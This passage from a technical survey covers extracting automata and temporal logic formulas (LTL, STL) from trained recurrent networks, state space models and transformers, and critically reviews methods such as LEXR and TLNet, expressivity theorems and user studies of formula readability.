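In Bowling and Freeway, by contrast, the minimised machines had only a single observation, so the policies ignored the screen and followed a fixed sequence of actions. This makes sense in Freeway, where the player mostly has to keep moving up, but is more surprising in Bowling. The machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing used both memory and observations. These differences could not have been inferred from the number of states alone.

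The machine describes the policy after rounding and further training, and this policy may differ from the original network's. A similar game score does not show that the two policies are the same, because different moves can win equally often.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, argue that minimisation can hide how a policy works because it merges states that lead to the same actions, even if they arise in different situations. For example, a policy might press "up" both while waiting for the ball and while chasing it, and the minimal machine could show one state for both. They therefore start from the unminimised machine and simplify it in ways that preserve the policy's decision points, where the observation determines what happens next. They also developed a tool that shows which parts of an observation matter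 for a decision, and applied the approach to seven Atari games and three control tasks.

Between decision points, the policy runs through a fixed series of states without using its observations. This distinguishes keeping one's place in a routine from remembering something on the screen earlier, two kinds of memory that can be hard to tell apart in a minimal machine. But the machine contains only transitions that occurred in the recorded games. If a state always has the same successor, the policy may be ignoring the screen, or the recorded games may not have included a different observation at that point. Playing from varied starting positions can help tell these cases apart.

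## 2020 to 2026: temporal logic formulas as explanations

An automaton needs a separate state for every combination of past events that matters, while a temporal logic formula can use a separate condition for each event. For example, the rule that each of ten symbols must occur at some point can be written as a conjunction of ten conditions of the form F a, which has 29 subformulas. The minimal DFA for the same rule has 1,024 states, one for each set of symbols seen so far. Ghosh and Neider wanted shorter descriptions of this kind, so in 2020 they built LEXR ("LTL explains RNNs"), which extracts an LTL formula from a recurrent acceptor.

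### Finding a smallest formula

LEXR relies on an algorithm from Neider and Gavran's *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018). The algorithm takes words labelled "accept" or "reject" and returns a formula that classifies all of them correctly. Neider and Gavran look for a formula with as few distinct subformulas as possible, because they expect people to find small formulas easier to understand. Without this restriction, it would be easy to construct a formula by describing the first position at which each accepted word differs from each rejected one and joining the descriptions with "and" and "or", but the result would merely list the examples.

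They leave the search to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true and false that satisfy a propositional formula. For a given size n, the subformulas become nodes numbered from 1 to n, with every part numbered before the whole that contains it. The solver then sets three groups of yes-or-no variables:

- the label of each node, which is either a symbol or an operator
- the left and right child of each operator
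- the truth value of each node at each position of each example word

The constraints allow only one label per node and require every child to have a lower number than its parent. They also make the truth values follow the meaning of the operators. Finally, node n must be true at the first position of every accepted word and false at the first position of every rejected one. For F(a ∧ X b) and the accepted word cab, the solver's values amount to this:

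| Node | Label | Left child | Right child | Positions in cab where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | b | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | X | 2 | – | 2 |
| 4 | ∧ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | F | 4 | – | 1 and 2 |

The algorithm starts with n = 1 and raises n by one whenever the solver proves that no solution exists. The first solution is therefore a smallest formula for the examples.

With few examples, a smallest formula can be far from the language they come from. Suppose the language is "some a is immediately followed by b":

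| Accepted | Rejected | A smallest formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab, cab | ba | ¬b (size 2) | the word does not start with b |
| ab, cab | ba, acb | c U X b (size 4) | after any number of c's come one symbol and then a b |

The formula c U X b wrongly accepts bb and rejects aab. Adding either word to the examples would rule it out.

Several formulas can share the smallest size, and the algorithm may return any of them. A user can request more solutions to see other possible explanations. The search also takes a lot of computation. Deciding whether any formula of a given size fits the examples is NP-complete for almost all standard versions of LTL, as ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon note in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026). Neider and Gavran therefore offer a second algorithm, which combines small formulas in a decision tree. It can handle hundreds of examples but does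 not guarantee the smallest result.

### The LEXR loop

A network may behave so differently on different kinds of words that no short formula describes its behaviour on all of them. Ghosh and Neider therefore let the user restrict the explanation with a query, which is also an LTL formula. LEXR looks for a formula that accepts exactly the words that satisfy the query and are accepted by the network. For example, if a network accepts the words made up only of a's or only of b's, the query F a ("a occurs") should give the answer G a ("every symbol is a").

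The system repeats these steps:

1. The learner finds a smallest formula for the words collected so far.
2. The verifier draws random words and compares the formula's answer with the correct one, which is "accept" only if the word satisfies the query and the network accepts it.
3. If they disagree on a word, the verifier gives that word and its correct label to the learner, and the loop starts again.
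4. If they agree on all the words, LEXR returns the formula.

The number of test words follows Mayr and Yovine's formula, so a formula that LEXR returns has the same PAC guarantee as their automata.

This guarantee is weak for narrow queries because it is based on errors over all words from the test distribution, including those outside the query. With three symbols, only one of the 59,049 words of length ten consists entirely of a's. If such words are this rare in the test distribution, the explanation "false" will pass for the query G a, whatever the network does with them.

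The guarantee also applies only if the loop ends. The learner can always find a formula for a finite set of words, but if no LTL formula comes close enough to the network's behaviour inside the query, the verifier may keep finding counterexamples forever. Users therefore limit the time or number of rounds. When LEXR reaches the limit, it returns its latest formula without the original guarantee. Mayr's weaker bound still applies, but Ghosh and Neider found that the error it allows can exceed 1, which makes the bound uninformative.

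### Results on small languages

Ghosh and Neider tested LEXR on six LSTMs, each with three layers and ten hidden units. All had scored more than 99.9% on their test words. The limits were ε = δ = 0.05 and 400 seconds per run, with 250 runs per experiment. For comparison, they modified Mayr and Yovine's automaton method so that it could handle queries. "Accuracy" in their results is agreement with the network inside the query, measured on separate test words, so it is a form of fidelity:

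| Network trained on | Query | Formula size | Formula accuracy | DFA states | DFA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a | F b | 5.0 | 100% | 27.3 | 98.5% |
| F a | false | 1.0 | 100% | 80.9 | 44.7% |
| F(a ∧ X b) | true | 5.0 | 100% | 3.0 | 100% |
| F(a ∧ X b) | F c | 6.9 | 56.9% | 43.7 | 99.0% |

LEXR failed in the last row because it ran out of time. The intended formula, F c ∧ F(a ∧ X b), has eight subformulas, and the search had reached about seven when the 400 seconds ended. A typical result was F(X b) ∧ (a U ¬X b), which would agree with the intended formula on 64% of random ten-symbol words. A formula that accepts every word would do better, agreeing on 68%. A search that tries formulas in order of size may find nothing useful until it reaches the right size.

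Some of the automaton results look wrong. Under the query "false", no word qualifies, so L* receives the answer "reject" to everything. It should immediately propose a one-state automaton, which no test could refute. It did so for the network trained on F(a ∧ X b), but for the one trained on F a, the method timed out with 80.9 states on average. A fault in the modified method seems a more likely explanation than Ghosh and Neider's suggestion that some languages are easier to learn as formulas than as automata. Their suggestion can't explain this case, since the empty language needs only one state.

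The same problem affects the test on balanced parentheses. LEXR reached 100% accuracy on nine of twelve queries, with no formula larger than 8, while the automata averaged 44 or more states on every query. One of these queries was again "false", so the automata were much larger than necessary.

LEXR's nine successes were also easy. Six of the nine formulas are "false", and the other three describe words that contain no parentheses. LEXR timed out, with an average accuracy of 54%, on the three queries that allow balanced words containing parentheses. No LTL formula can define balanced parentheses exactly, and LEXR did not find a good approximation within the time limit.

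### A network that broke its rule

The most informative network was trained on G(a → X b), "every a is immediately followed by b". It made no errors on its test set. With the query "true", LEXR should have returned this rule, which has size 5. Instead it returned a formula of size 7:

G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c))

LEXR ruled out the intended formula because the verifier found a 34-symbol word that violates it but that the network accepts. The word begins with abcabacb, where the third a is followed by c.

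The formula LEXR returned is hard to read, but it is equivalent to G(a → X(c U b)), a looser rule that allows c's between an a and its b. This is because the inner condition always holds at a position with b or c, and at a position with a it holds only if the a is followed by any number of c's and then a b. The 34-symbol word fits this looser rule, since the c after its third a is followed by a b.

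The counterexample proves that the network can break the intended rule, but the evidence does not show that the network has learned the looser one. The learner has to fit every counterexample exactly, so a single odd acceptance permanently rules out the intended formula, even if that formula describes the network almost everywhere else. The PAC guarantee can't distinguish the two rules either, because they disagree on less than 1% of random words of 34 symbols, well within the permitted 5%. An engineer could test the looser rule directly by giving the network words such as acb and accb.

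LEXR exposed similar faults in a network that was trained to recognise email addresses and had scored 99.97% on about 3,800 test words. The network accepted some addresses that start with a digit and some that contain two @ signs, though its training rule forbids both. The formulas for these queries mostly describe which symbol stands at a fixed position, so they reveal little about what the network had learned. The corresponding automata were more accurate but had more than 100 states on average.

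### Signals with real values

LTL needs a finite set of symbols, but sensors produce numbers. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces symbols with inequalities and gives the temporal operators a time interval. For example, G[0,4](x < 30) means that x stays below 30 from time 0 to time 4.

An STL formula also has a robustness value, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates it. For an inequality such as x < 30, the robustness at each time is the margin, 30 − x. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value in its interval and "eventually" the largest. Here is a temperature signal with five readings:

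| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 23 |
| margin for x < 30 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| margin for x > 25 | −7 | −4 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

The robustness of G[0,4](x < 30) is 3, the smallest margin in its row. The robustness of F[0,2](x > 25) is −1, the largest of the first three margins in its row, so the signal violates this formula. The robustness of their conjunction is the smaller of the two values, −1, so changing each reading by less than 1 degree cannot make the signal satisfy it. If every reading were 2 degrees higher, both formulas would have robustness 1 and the conjunction would hold.

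Because robustness is a number, a neural network can use it as an input. *ECATS* (Ferfoglia, Saveri and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier that compares a signal with a fixed collection of STL formulas and gives the most relevant ones as its explanation. The classifier uses attention and is not recurrent. On 200 speed signals from a train's cruise control, its accuracy averaged 96.5% over five runs.

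One explanation for a normal signal is ¬(x ≤ 35.9 U[11,36] x ≥ 31.5). Since nearly all signals stay below 35.9, this amounts to "x does not reach 31.5 between times 11 and 36". Ferfoglia and colleagues adjust the thresholds afterwards to make each formula separate the two classes more clearly, so the printed formula may explain the data better than it explains the network.

### Formulas for robot policies

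Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, also use temporal logic formulas to describe the behaviour of trained robots. They trained the robots with the standard PPO and SAC algorithms from the Stable-Baselines3 library, which do not use recurrent networks. But their method, TLNet, needs only recordings of a robot's behaviour, so it would work for a recurrent policy too.

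Every TLNet formula has the same outline: "eventually" a task and "always" a constraint. The user supplies a list of conditions, such as "the robot is at the goal", and TLNet gives each condition a weight in each part. Training adjusts the weights until the formula's robustness distinguishes 500 recordings of the policy from 500 recordings of random movement. TLNet drops conditions that behave much the same in both sets, discourages repetition, and repeatedly removes the smallest weights and retrains. Yuasa and colleagues ran it ten times for each policy:

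| Task | Most frequent formula, without weights | Share of runs | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| capture the flag, against an opponent that goes for the flag | eventually reach the red flag; always be at the red flag or have no opponent at the blue flag | 60% | 0.95 |
| push a block past an obstacle | eventually have the block at the target; always have the grip on the block or the block at the target | 100% | 0.99 |
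| drive to a goal while a chaser follows | eventually reach the goal; never touch the chaser | 70% | 0.97 |

The formulas are much shorter than those of NN-TLI, an earlier network-based method, and about equally accurate. Yuasa and colleagues also interpret the weights. The condition "no opponent at the blue flag" has a weight of 0.70 when the opponent goes for the flag and 0.56 when the opponent sometimes fights instead. They attribute the lower weight to a less defensive policy.

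The accuracy figures are poor evidence that TLNet finds the right constraints. Accuracy measures how well a formula distinguishes the policy from random movement. A robot that moves at random rarely completes the task, so the part of the formula that describes the task is nearly enough to tell the two apart. In the driving task, another method returned only "eventually reach the goal" and scored 0.96, compared with TLNet's 0.97. In the block task, TLNet scored 0.99 without finding the constraint that the grip must not touch the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues think the grip touched the obstacle too rarely in the recordings for TLNet to find it. Recordings of a robot that completes the task but ignores the obstacle would provide a harder test.

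### How many examples determine a formula

LEXR and TLNet both infer a formula from finitely many examples. Ten Cate and colleagues asked when a finite set of examples can rule out every formula with a different meaning. On finite words, it rarely can. Suppose a network answers correctly for "a occurs" on every test word, and the longest test word has 1,000 symbols. Its answers also fit "a occurs among the first 1,000 symbols". Longer test words could rule out that formula, but the answers would still fit one with a higher limit.

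Ten Cate and colleagues worked out exactly which sets of operators avoid this problem. They found six, all very limited. None contains "until", and none contains both "and" and "or".

The result is less discouraging for a learner that tries formulas in a fixed order, such as from smallest to largest. "A occurs" has size 2, whereas "a occurs among the first 1,000 symbols" needs a far larger formula, so the learner tries the short one first. For any target formula, only finitely many others come earlier in the order, and one word is enough to rule out each of those with a different meaning. So a finite set of examples is always enough for the learner to return the right formula and never change it. The set may be very large, though, and the learner cannot detect when it has seen enough. The argument also holds only if some LTL formula defines the network's language.

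Another option is to use patterns as examples. Two patterns are enough for "a occurs": every word containing an a belongs to the language, and every word without one does not. But each pattern covers infinitely many words, so testing alone can't show that a network follows it.

### Whether people understand the formulas

Neider and Gavran, Ghosh and Neider, and Yuasa and colleagues all treat short formulas as easier to understand, but none tested this on readers. Yuasa and colleagues list user studies as future work. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that call temporal logic or similar specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors. One argument for STL, also made in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), is that its expressions are easy to turn into natural language.

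Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win and, if not, whether no such plan existed or some could lose. Each participant judged 30 cases, shown as raw formulas, indented English or decision trees.

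On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 possible cases were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. This error is worrying for safety checks, because the reader has to notice what a rule fails to prevent.

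Participants who were more familiar with formal methods did modestly better (a rank correlation of 0.28). Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. They did not answer significantly better with the English text or the decision trees than with the raw formulas, so the notation was probably not the main difficulty. To answer correctly, they had to think through every plan the rule allowed, which is much harder than putting the rule into words.

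*Little Tricky Logic* (2022), which describes four rounds of tests with researchers and learners over two years, supports this distinction. According to Siu and colleagues, its participants often misunderstood "eventually" and "until" and made many mistakes when translating English into LTL. They tended to do well when translating LTL into English, which is what the reader of an extracted formula has to do first. However, all of them had some training in formal methods or already knew LTL.

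Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, but their specifications all had between 17 and 49 symbols. Most of LEXR's formulas are shorter, so the experiment does not show whether people would understand them. Counting subformulas is also a crude measure of readability. LEXR's formula for the network that broke its rule, G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c)), and the much clearer G(a → X(c U b)) both have size 7, so a learner that ranks formulas only by size would rank them equally.

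## 2023 to 2026: which temporal logic matches which architecture

LEXR can search forever if no LTL formula describes the network. Since 2023, researchers have proved theorems that settle whether this can happen for some architectures. A lower bound shows that for every formula of some logic, a network of the given kind computes it, so an engineer learns what the architecture can do. An upper bound shows that the logic can define whatever any network of that kind computes. Only an upper bound guarantees that a formula exists for each trained network, including one that has learned its task wrongly. If the architecture can also compute languages outside the logic, a search for an exact formula may fail because none exists.

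### Cascades of recurrent units

In an ordinary recurrent layer, every hidden unit reads the previous values of all the others. In a recurrent neural cascade, the units have an order, and each reads only the external input, its own previous value and the previous values of the units before it. No loop therefore runs through two or more units. Unit i computes

new xᵢ = tanh(wᵢ · old xᵢ + βᵢ(input, old x₁, …, old xᵢ₋₁))

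where wᵢ is its recurrent weight and βᵢ is a small feedforward network. The one-unit network hₜ = tanh(3hₜ₋₁ + 6xₜ), which remembers whether a 1 has occurred, is the smallest example.

*On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2023) proved that if all recurrent weights are positive, the regular languages these cascades recognise are exactly the star-free ones, which are the languages LTL can define. The result covers sign units, which output only −1 or +1, and tanh units.

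To show that cascades can recognise every star-free language, they use the fact that chains of flip-flops can do so, which follows from a theorem that Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965. It remains to show that one unit can act as a flip-flop. With a recurrent weight of 3, their conditions give these ranges:

| Amount that β adds | New value of the unit | Flip-flop operation |
|---|---|---|
| 4.15 or more | above 0.81, whatever the old value | set |
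| between −1.30 and 1.30 | above 0.81 if it was above, below −0.81 if it was below | hold |
| −4.15 or less | below −0.81, whatever the old value | reset |

The one-unit network adds 6 when it reads a 1 and nothing when it reads a 0, so a 1 sets the bit and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Two such units in a cascade can replace p and d, the threshold units that recognised "some a is immediately followed by b".

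The other half of the proof shows that these cascades recognise no other regular languages. When a unit's weight is positive, its new value is an increasing function of its old one. If the same input repeats, the value therefore keeps moving in the direction it first moved, and because it stays between −1 and 1, it settles. Each later unit in the cascade then receives inputs that settle, so it settles too. Such a cascade cannot recognise parity, because the answer must keep switching between "accept" and "reject" as more a's arrive.

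The argument holds only if the output is still definite at the point where the state settles. The unit with a recurrent weight of 0.9 does not meet this condition, because it approaches 0 during a long run of 0s whether or not a 1 has occurred.

The printed proof also has a gap, because it assumes that every automaton that is not star-free keeps changing state under some single repeated symbol. The language (abab)\*, an even number of ab's, is a counterexample. Repeating a or b alone soon leads to the trap state, and only repeating the pair ab keeps the automaton changing state. Looking at the network every two steps seems to repair the argument, since two increasing updates combined are still an increasing update.

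### Identity inputs and three states per unit

The 2023 theorem leaves open whether positive-weight cascades can also recognise languages that are not regular. Their hidden values are exact real numbers, and Siegelmann and Sontag's networks used exact numbers to store unlimited memory. Knorozova and Ronca (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity*, ruled this out for languages with an identity element, a symbol that we can insert or delete anywhere without changing the answer. For such languages, a positive-weight cascade can recognise only the star-free ones, and a corresponding result holds for other discrete outputs:

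| Task | Identity input | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| has p occurred? | no event | yes |
| do the bits so far add up to exactly 16? | 0 | yes |
| sum of integers from 0 to 6, modulo 7 | 0 | no |
| sign of a running sum of +1, 0 and −1 | 0 | no |
| is the agent at the goal, on a finite grid? | "stayed" | yes |
| is the agent at the goal, on an infinite grid? | "stayed" | no |

Knorozova and Ronca call identity elements ubiquitous, but some simple languages have none. Over the alphabet {a, b, c}, the language "some a is immediately followed by b" contains ab but not acb, so c is not an identity, and neither a nor b is one. The language "an a comes anywhere before a b" has c as an identity.

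The proof replaces each unit with a three-state automaton. If we feed the network the identity input repeatedly after some word, the answer cannot change, and the hidden state settles at a resting point. Two hidden states that settle at the same resting point must therefore give the same answers for every continuation. For a single unit, the resting points are the solutions of x = tanh(wx + v), and there are at most three. Once the earlier units have come to rest, v is constant for the next unit, so that unit also has at most three resting points. A cascade of n units thus has an equivalent DFA with at most 3ⁿ states.

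A unit with recurrent weight 3 can use all three. Start it at 0, and let β add 6 on an a, −6 on a b and nothing on a c:

| Resting point | What the word so far contains | on a | on b | on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | neither a nor b | 0.995 | −0.995 | 0 |
| 0.995 | the latest symbol other than c is a | 0.995 | −0.995 | 0.995 |
| −0.995 | the latest symbol other than c is b | 0.995 | −0.995 | −0.995 |

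The middle state is fragile. A disturbance of 0.001 roughly triples with every c, and after seven c's the value is about 0.95, as if an a had occurred. Only the two outer states are reliable in a unit that has to tolerate noise, so such a unit is a flip-flop.

For ten units the bound is 59,049 states, and nobody could read an automaton of that size.

### Negative weights and loops

A single negative recurrent weight can let a network recognise a language that LTL cannot define. Consider a sign unit with recurrent weight −1 and no input, so that xₜ = sign(−xₜ₋₁). If it starts at +1, it changes sign with each symbol. If the network accepts at +1, it therefore accepts exactly the words of even length. No LTL formula defines this language, because on words made only of a's, every formula has the same truth value beyond some length and so misclassifies half of the longer words.

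Knorozova and Ronca show that the inputs that make a positive-weight unit hold its bit make a negative-weight unit flip it. A negative-weight unit can therefore set, reset and flip its bit, but not hold it. It can count steps, but it cannot flip its bit on every a and hold it on every c, as parity requires. A second-order unit, which multiplies its old value by a function of the input, can both flip and hold. Nobody has yet determined exactly which languages a cascade of ordinary units can recognize when negative weights are allowed.

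Loops between units have a still larger effect. Knorozova and Ronca prove that such loops allow networks of flip-flop units to recognise every regular language. Ordinary recurrent layers contain these loops, and Weiss and colleagues extracted from GRUs correct automata for Tomita grammar 5, which requires counting modulo 2. So no theorem of this kind guarantees an LTL formula for most of the networks in the extraction experiments.

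### State space models

Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, carried out a similar analysis for state space models. Each layer of these models computes

hₜ = gate(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ)

and a feedforward network then calculates the layer's output from hₜ and xₜ. In diagonal models, such as those with S6 layers, the gate may depend on the input, but it multiplies each component of h separately and by a number that is never negative. In time-invariant models, such as those with S4 layers, the gate is the same matrix at every step but may mix the components.

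To translate a formula into a model, Alsmann and colleagues give every subformula its own component and evaluate the innermost subformulas first. The number of layers equals the depth to which the formula nests its operators. For "p since q", the gate is the truth value of p and the increment is the truth value of q:

hₜ = pₜ · hₜ₋₁ + qₜ

The layer's output is 1 if hₜ is at least 1, and 0 otherwise:

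| Step | p | q | h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When p fails at step 4, the gate closes and erases the memory, so the gate has to depend on the input. "Once p" needs no such gate, because hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + pₜ simply counts the occurrences of p.

"Yesterday p" uses hₜ = hₜ₋₁/4 + pₜ, an encoding that Alsmann and colleagues take from Sarrof and colleagues. If p is true, then false, then true, h is 1, 0.25 and 1.0625. Values of p from before the previous step add at most 1/12 in total, so an h between 1 and 13/12 means that p is true now and was false one step ago. The four combinations of present and previous value fall into four separate intervals, which the feedforward network can tell apart.

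A time-invariant model can track the position modulo m by rotating a single 1 through m components. With m = 2, the state alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the model recognises words of even length, as the sign unit does.

What a model can compute also depends on its numerical precision. With fixed precision, every number has the same number of bits however long the word is. With logarithmic precision, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the word's length, which is enough to count occurrences. The table lists what each kind of model can express at least:

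| Gates | Fixed precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| diagonal | yesterday, once, since | also comparisons of counts |
| time-invariant | yesterday, once, position modulo m | also comparisons of counts |
| both kinds of layer in one model | yesterday, once, since, position modulo m | also comparisons of counts |
| any matrix that depends on the input | all regular languages | all regular languages |

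The last row comes from earlier work by Merrill and colleagues. All four rows are lower bounds, so they do not guarantee a formula for a trained model. For diagonal models with fixed precision, an upper bound follows from an argument much like the one for cascades. When a symbol repeats, each component can move in only one direction, so it eventually stops because it has finitely many possible values. Alsmann and colleagues use this to prove that these models cannot recognise (aa)\*, the set of words consisting of an even number of a's.

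The argument extends to any repeated word if we check the state once per repetition. A finite-state machine is counter-free if its state, checked this way, eventually stops changing for every repeated word, so each of these models computes a star-free language, which an LTL formula can define. Sarrof and colleagues had already proved a similar result in 2024 under certain restrictions. The ban on negative gates is necessary because a single component with gate −1 on an a and +1 on every other symbol computes parity, which is not star-free.

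Time-invariant models are less well understood. Alsmann and colleagues conjecture that with fixed precision they cannot recognise "a since b" over the symbols a, b and c. The gate is the same for b and c, so these symbols can differ only in what they add to the state, and the state may eventually no longer show which came last. A proof is difficult because the components interact and rounding makes the arithmetic irregular. If the conjecture holds, a search for an exact formula for such a model could leave out "a since b".

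With logarithmic precision, diagonal models can recognise languages for which no DFA exists, such as n a's followed by n b's and n c's. A short formula with counts describes this language by requiring that no a comes after a b or a c, no b comes after a c, and the three symbols occur equally often. Real hardware has fixed precision, but counts stay exact up to about 16.8 million in 32-bit floating point, so on shorter words the formula with counts may well be the better description.

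### Transformers and masked attention

In a transformer, each position collects information from other positions through attention. In a masked transformer, it can collect information only from the positions before it. Theorists often study hard attention, which picks the single position with the highest score, because it is easier to analyse than softmax attention, the weighted average that real models use.

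Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, start from three earlier equivalences for masked transformers that accept or reject whole words and have no position encodings:

| Attention | Same languages as |
|---|---|
| hard, with ties going to the latest position | all of past LTL |
| hard, with ties going to the earliest position | formulas whose only temporal operator is "once before" |
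| softmax, fixed precision | formulas whose only temporal operator is "once before" |

The rule for ties matters because attention that breaks ties in favour of the latest position can evaluate "since" directly. The truth of "p since q" depends on the latest position where q holds or p fails. The formula is true if q holds there and false otherwise, because p has then failed since the last q.

These equivalences are exact, so every transformer of these kinds has a formula, but they also restrict what the formula can contain. "Once before" can express that an a came somewhere before a b, but over the symbols a, b and c it cannot express that the a came immediately before the b. So no softmax transformer of the kind in the table recognises "some a is immediately followed by b" on words of every length. Position encodings add expressive power. Alsmann and colleagues point out that for hard attention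 these encodings supply the position modulo m, much as time-invariant layers do in a state space model.

Language models predict the next symbol instead of classifying a finished word, and this can change which languages they define. For example, to define the language in which no a is immediately followed by b, a next-symbol predictor only has to forbid b whenever the current symbol is a, which requires no attention. A transformer that classifies the finished word has to check for ab anywhere in it, which the "once before" fragment cannot express. Yang and colleagues prove that for both kinds of transformer limited to "once before", next-symbol predictors are strictly more powerful than classifiers. For hard attention that breaks ties toward the latest position, predictors and classifiers define the same languages.

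Even for this last kind, the two uses differ when probabilities are involved. A transformer that scores finished words can produce only finitely many different scores, and the words that receive any given score form a star-free set. A language model multiplies one probability per symbol, so it can give words infinitely many different probabilities. For example, if it always stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise writes another a, the words have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

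Yang and colleagues also show that language models with this kind of attention define the same probability distributions as counter-free DFAs with a next-symbol distribution in each state. An exact explanation would therefore be a list of LTL formulas and, for each combination of their truth values, a distribution over the next symbol. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata of nearly this form from recurrent networks in 2019. However, some counter-free probabilistic automata with several possible transitions per symbol have no deterministic equivalent.

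### What training finds

A theorem that some network can compute a language does not show that training will find that network. In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025) tested whether training succeeds on properties of infinite sequences, which they took from LTL formulas for lifts, arbiters and traffic lights. Each formula had an equivalent deterministic Büchi automaton, a machine that accepts an infinite sequence if its run visits accepting states infinitely often.

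A network can read only finite words, so Pert and colleagues used infinite sequences that eventually repeat and wrote each one as u$v, meaning u followed by v repeated forever. For example, c$cb stands for ccbcbcb… and satisfies the property G F b ("b occurs again and again"), but cb$c does not. An encoded word satisfies this property exactly when a b occurs after the $.

They trained one ordinary recurrent layer with 256 units on each of 27 tasks, using encoded words of 2 to 64 symbols, and tested it on words of up to 512 symbols:

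| Accuracy on words of 65 to 512 symbols | Tasks |
|---|---|
| above 99.9% | 23 |
| 98% to 99.9% | 2 |
| 81.5% and 76.8% | 2 |

The Büchi automata had 3 to 105 states, and their size did not correlate significantly with accuracy on long words (r = 0.115). These sizes probably understate the difficulty, because the network reads v only once and may have to work out where v leads from several possible states, and a DFA for the encoded words can be much larger than the Büchi automaton.

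The two networks that failed were perfect on words of up to 64 symbols. Accuracy began to fall at about 300 symbols for one and 345 for the other, then dropped to 50%, which is chance. For these networks, the training formula would have perfect fidelity on short words and very low fidelity on long ones.

In both cases the automaton had an accepting state that no symbol leads out of. Pert and colleagues suspect that the networks failed to remember that they had reached it, but have not confirmed this. In theory this is among the easiest things to remember, since a single unit with a recurrent weight of 3 can do it, but training did not settle on such weights. During training, one network was at first perfect on words of 512 symbols and later fell to chance, while the other kept switching between perfect and chance accuracy.

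The successes also call for caution. Each task was run with only one random seed. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express properties such as F G a ("from some point on, always a"). When generating words to reject, Pert and colleagues kept the run through v away from accepting states, which leaves out the harder cases where v passes through an accepting state the first time but not in later repetitions. The networks were also fully recurrent, so even perfect test scores do not guarantee that an LTL formula describes what they learned.

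### From trained weights to a formula

None of these papers gives a practical procedure for extracting a formula from trained weights. The construction for cascades starts with an automaton and assigns a unit to each of its flip-flops, and the one for state space models starts with a formula and assigns a component to each subformula. Training a network does not produce such an assignment. Pert and colleagues mention adapting existing automata extraction methods to their networks as future work.

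The 2024 proof by Knorozova and Ronca suggests a way to extract an automaton from a positive-weight cascade with an identity input. The method feeds the network the identity until its state settles, then records the resting point. It then feeds in each symbol in turn from that point, lets the network settle again, and continues until no new resting points appear. The search must end because there are at most 3ⁿ resting points. Unlike the grid method, it needs no choice of cuts. But a trained network would have to ignore the identity input exactly, and converting the automaton into a formula can still make the description vastly longer.

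The bound on the number of states could also let exhaustive tests replace the random tests of black-box extraction. If two DFAs with N and M states accept different languages, they disagree on some word of at most N + M − 2 symbols. A cascade of two positive-weight units has at most nine states, so testing all words of up to ten symbols is enough to prove that a three-state DFA describes it exactly. For a three-symbol alphabet, that is 88,573 words. For ten units, the words would have up to 59,050 symbols, and there would be too many to test. Even with two units, the proof depends on the network having an identity input, which no finite number of tests can establish.

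## 2017 to 2026: tests of whether extracted explanations are reliable

For most trained networks, no theorem limits the number of states, so nobody can prove by exhaustive testing that an extracted automaton matches the network. A perfect test score is not proof either, because Weiss and colleagues, and Ghosh and Neider, found networks with perfect scores that broke the rules they were meant to learn. Several groups have therefore tested the extraction methods, mostly on languages whose correct automaton they already knew.

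### Clusters in the hidden space

Methods that group hidden vectors assume that histories with the same meaning produce vectors that lie close together and apart from the rest. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) call this the clustering hypothesis in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. Kolen had criticized it in 1993, and Casey's reply applies only to networks that tolerate noise. Muškardin and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 1,350 networks (ordinary recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs) that they had trained on regular languages.

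They ran each validation word through both the network and the language's minimal DFA, recording the hidden vector and the DFA's state after every symbol. They then trained linear classifiers on the vectors, labelled by DFA state, to test whether flat boundaries can separate the states. They also ran four clustering algorithms to test whether the states can be found without labels, and scored how often a cluster mixed vectors from different DFA states.

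A network can pass the test with labels but fail the test without them. For example, a cut at 0 perfectly separates the two states of the one-unit network with a recurrent weight of 0.9, but a long run of 0s brings values from both states so close to 0 that an algorithm that groups nearby values would merge them.

Muškardin and colleagues report that the hidden vectors of well-trained networks are separable and that the clustering hypothesis held in most of the cases they examined. This is reasonable support for the older extraction methods. However, an engineer can't use this result to determine whether the hypothesis holds for a particular network, because computing the score requires the correct DFA, which the engineer is usually trying to find.

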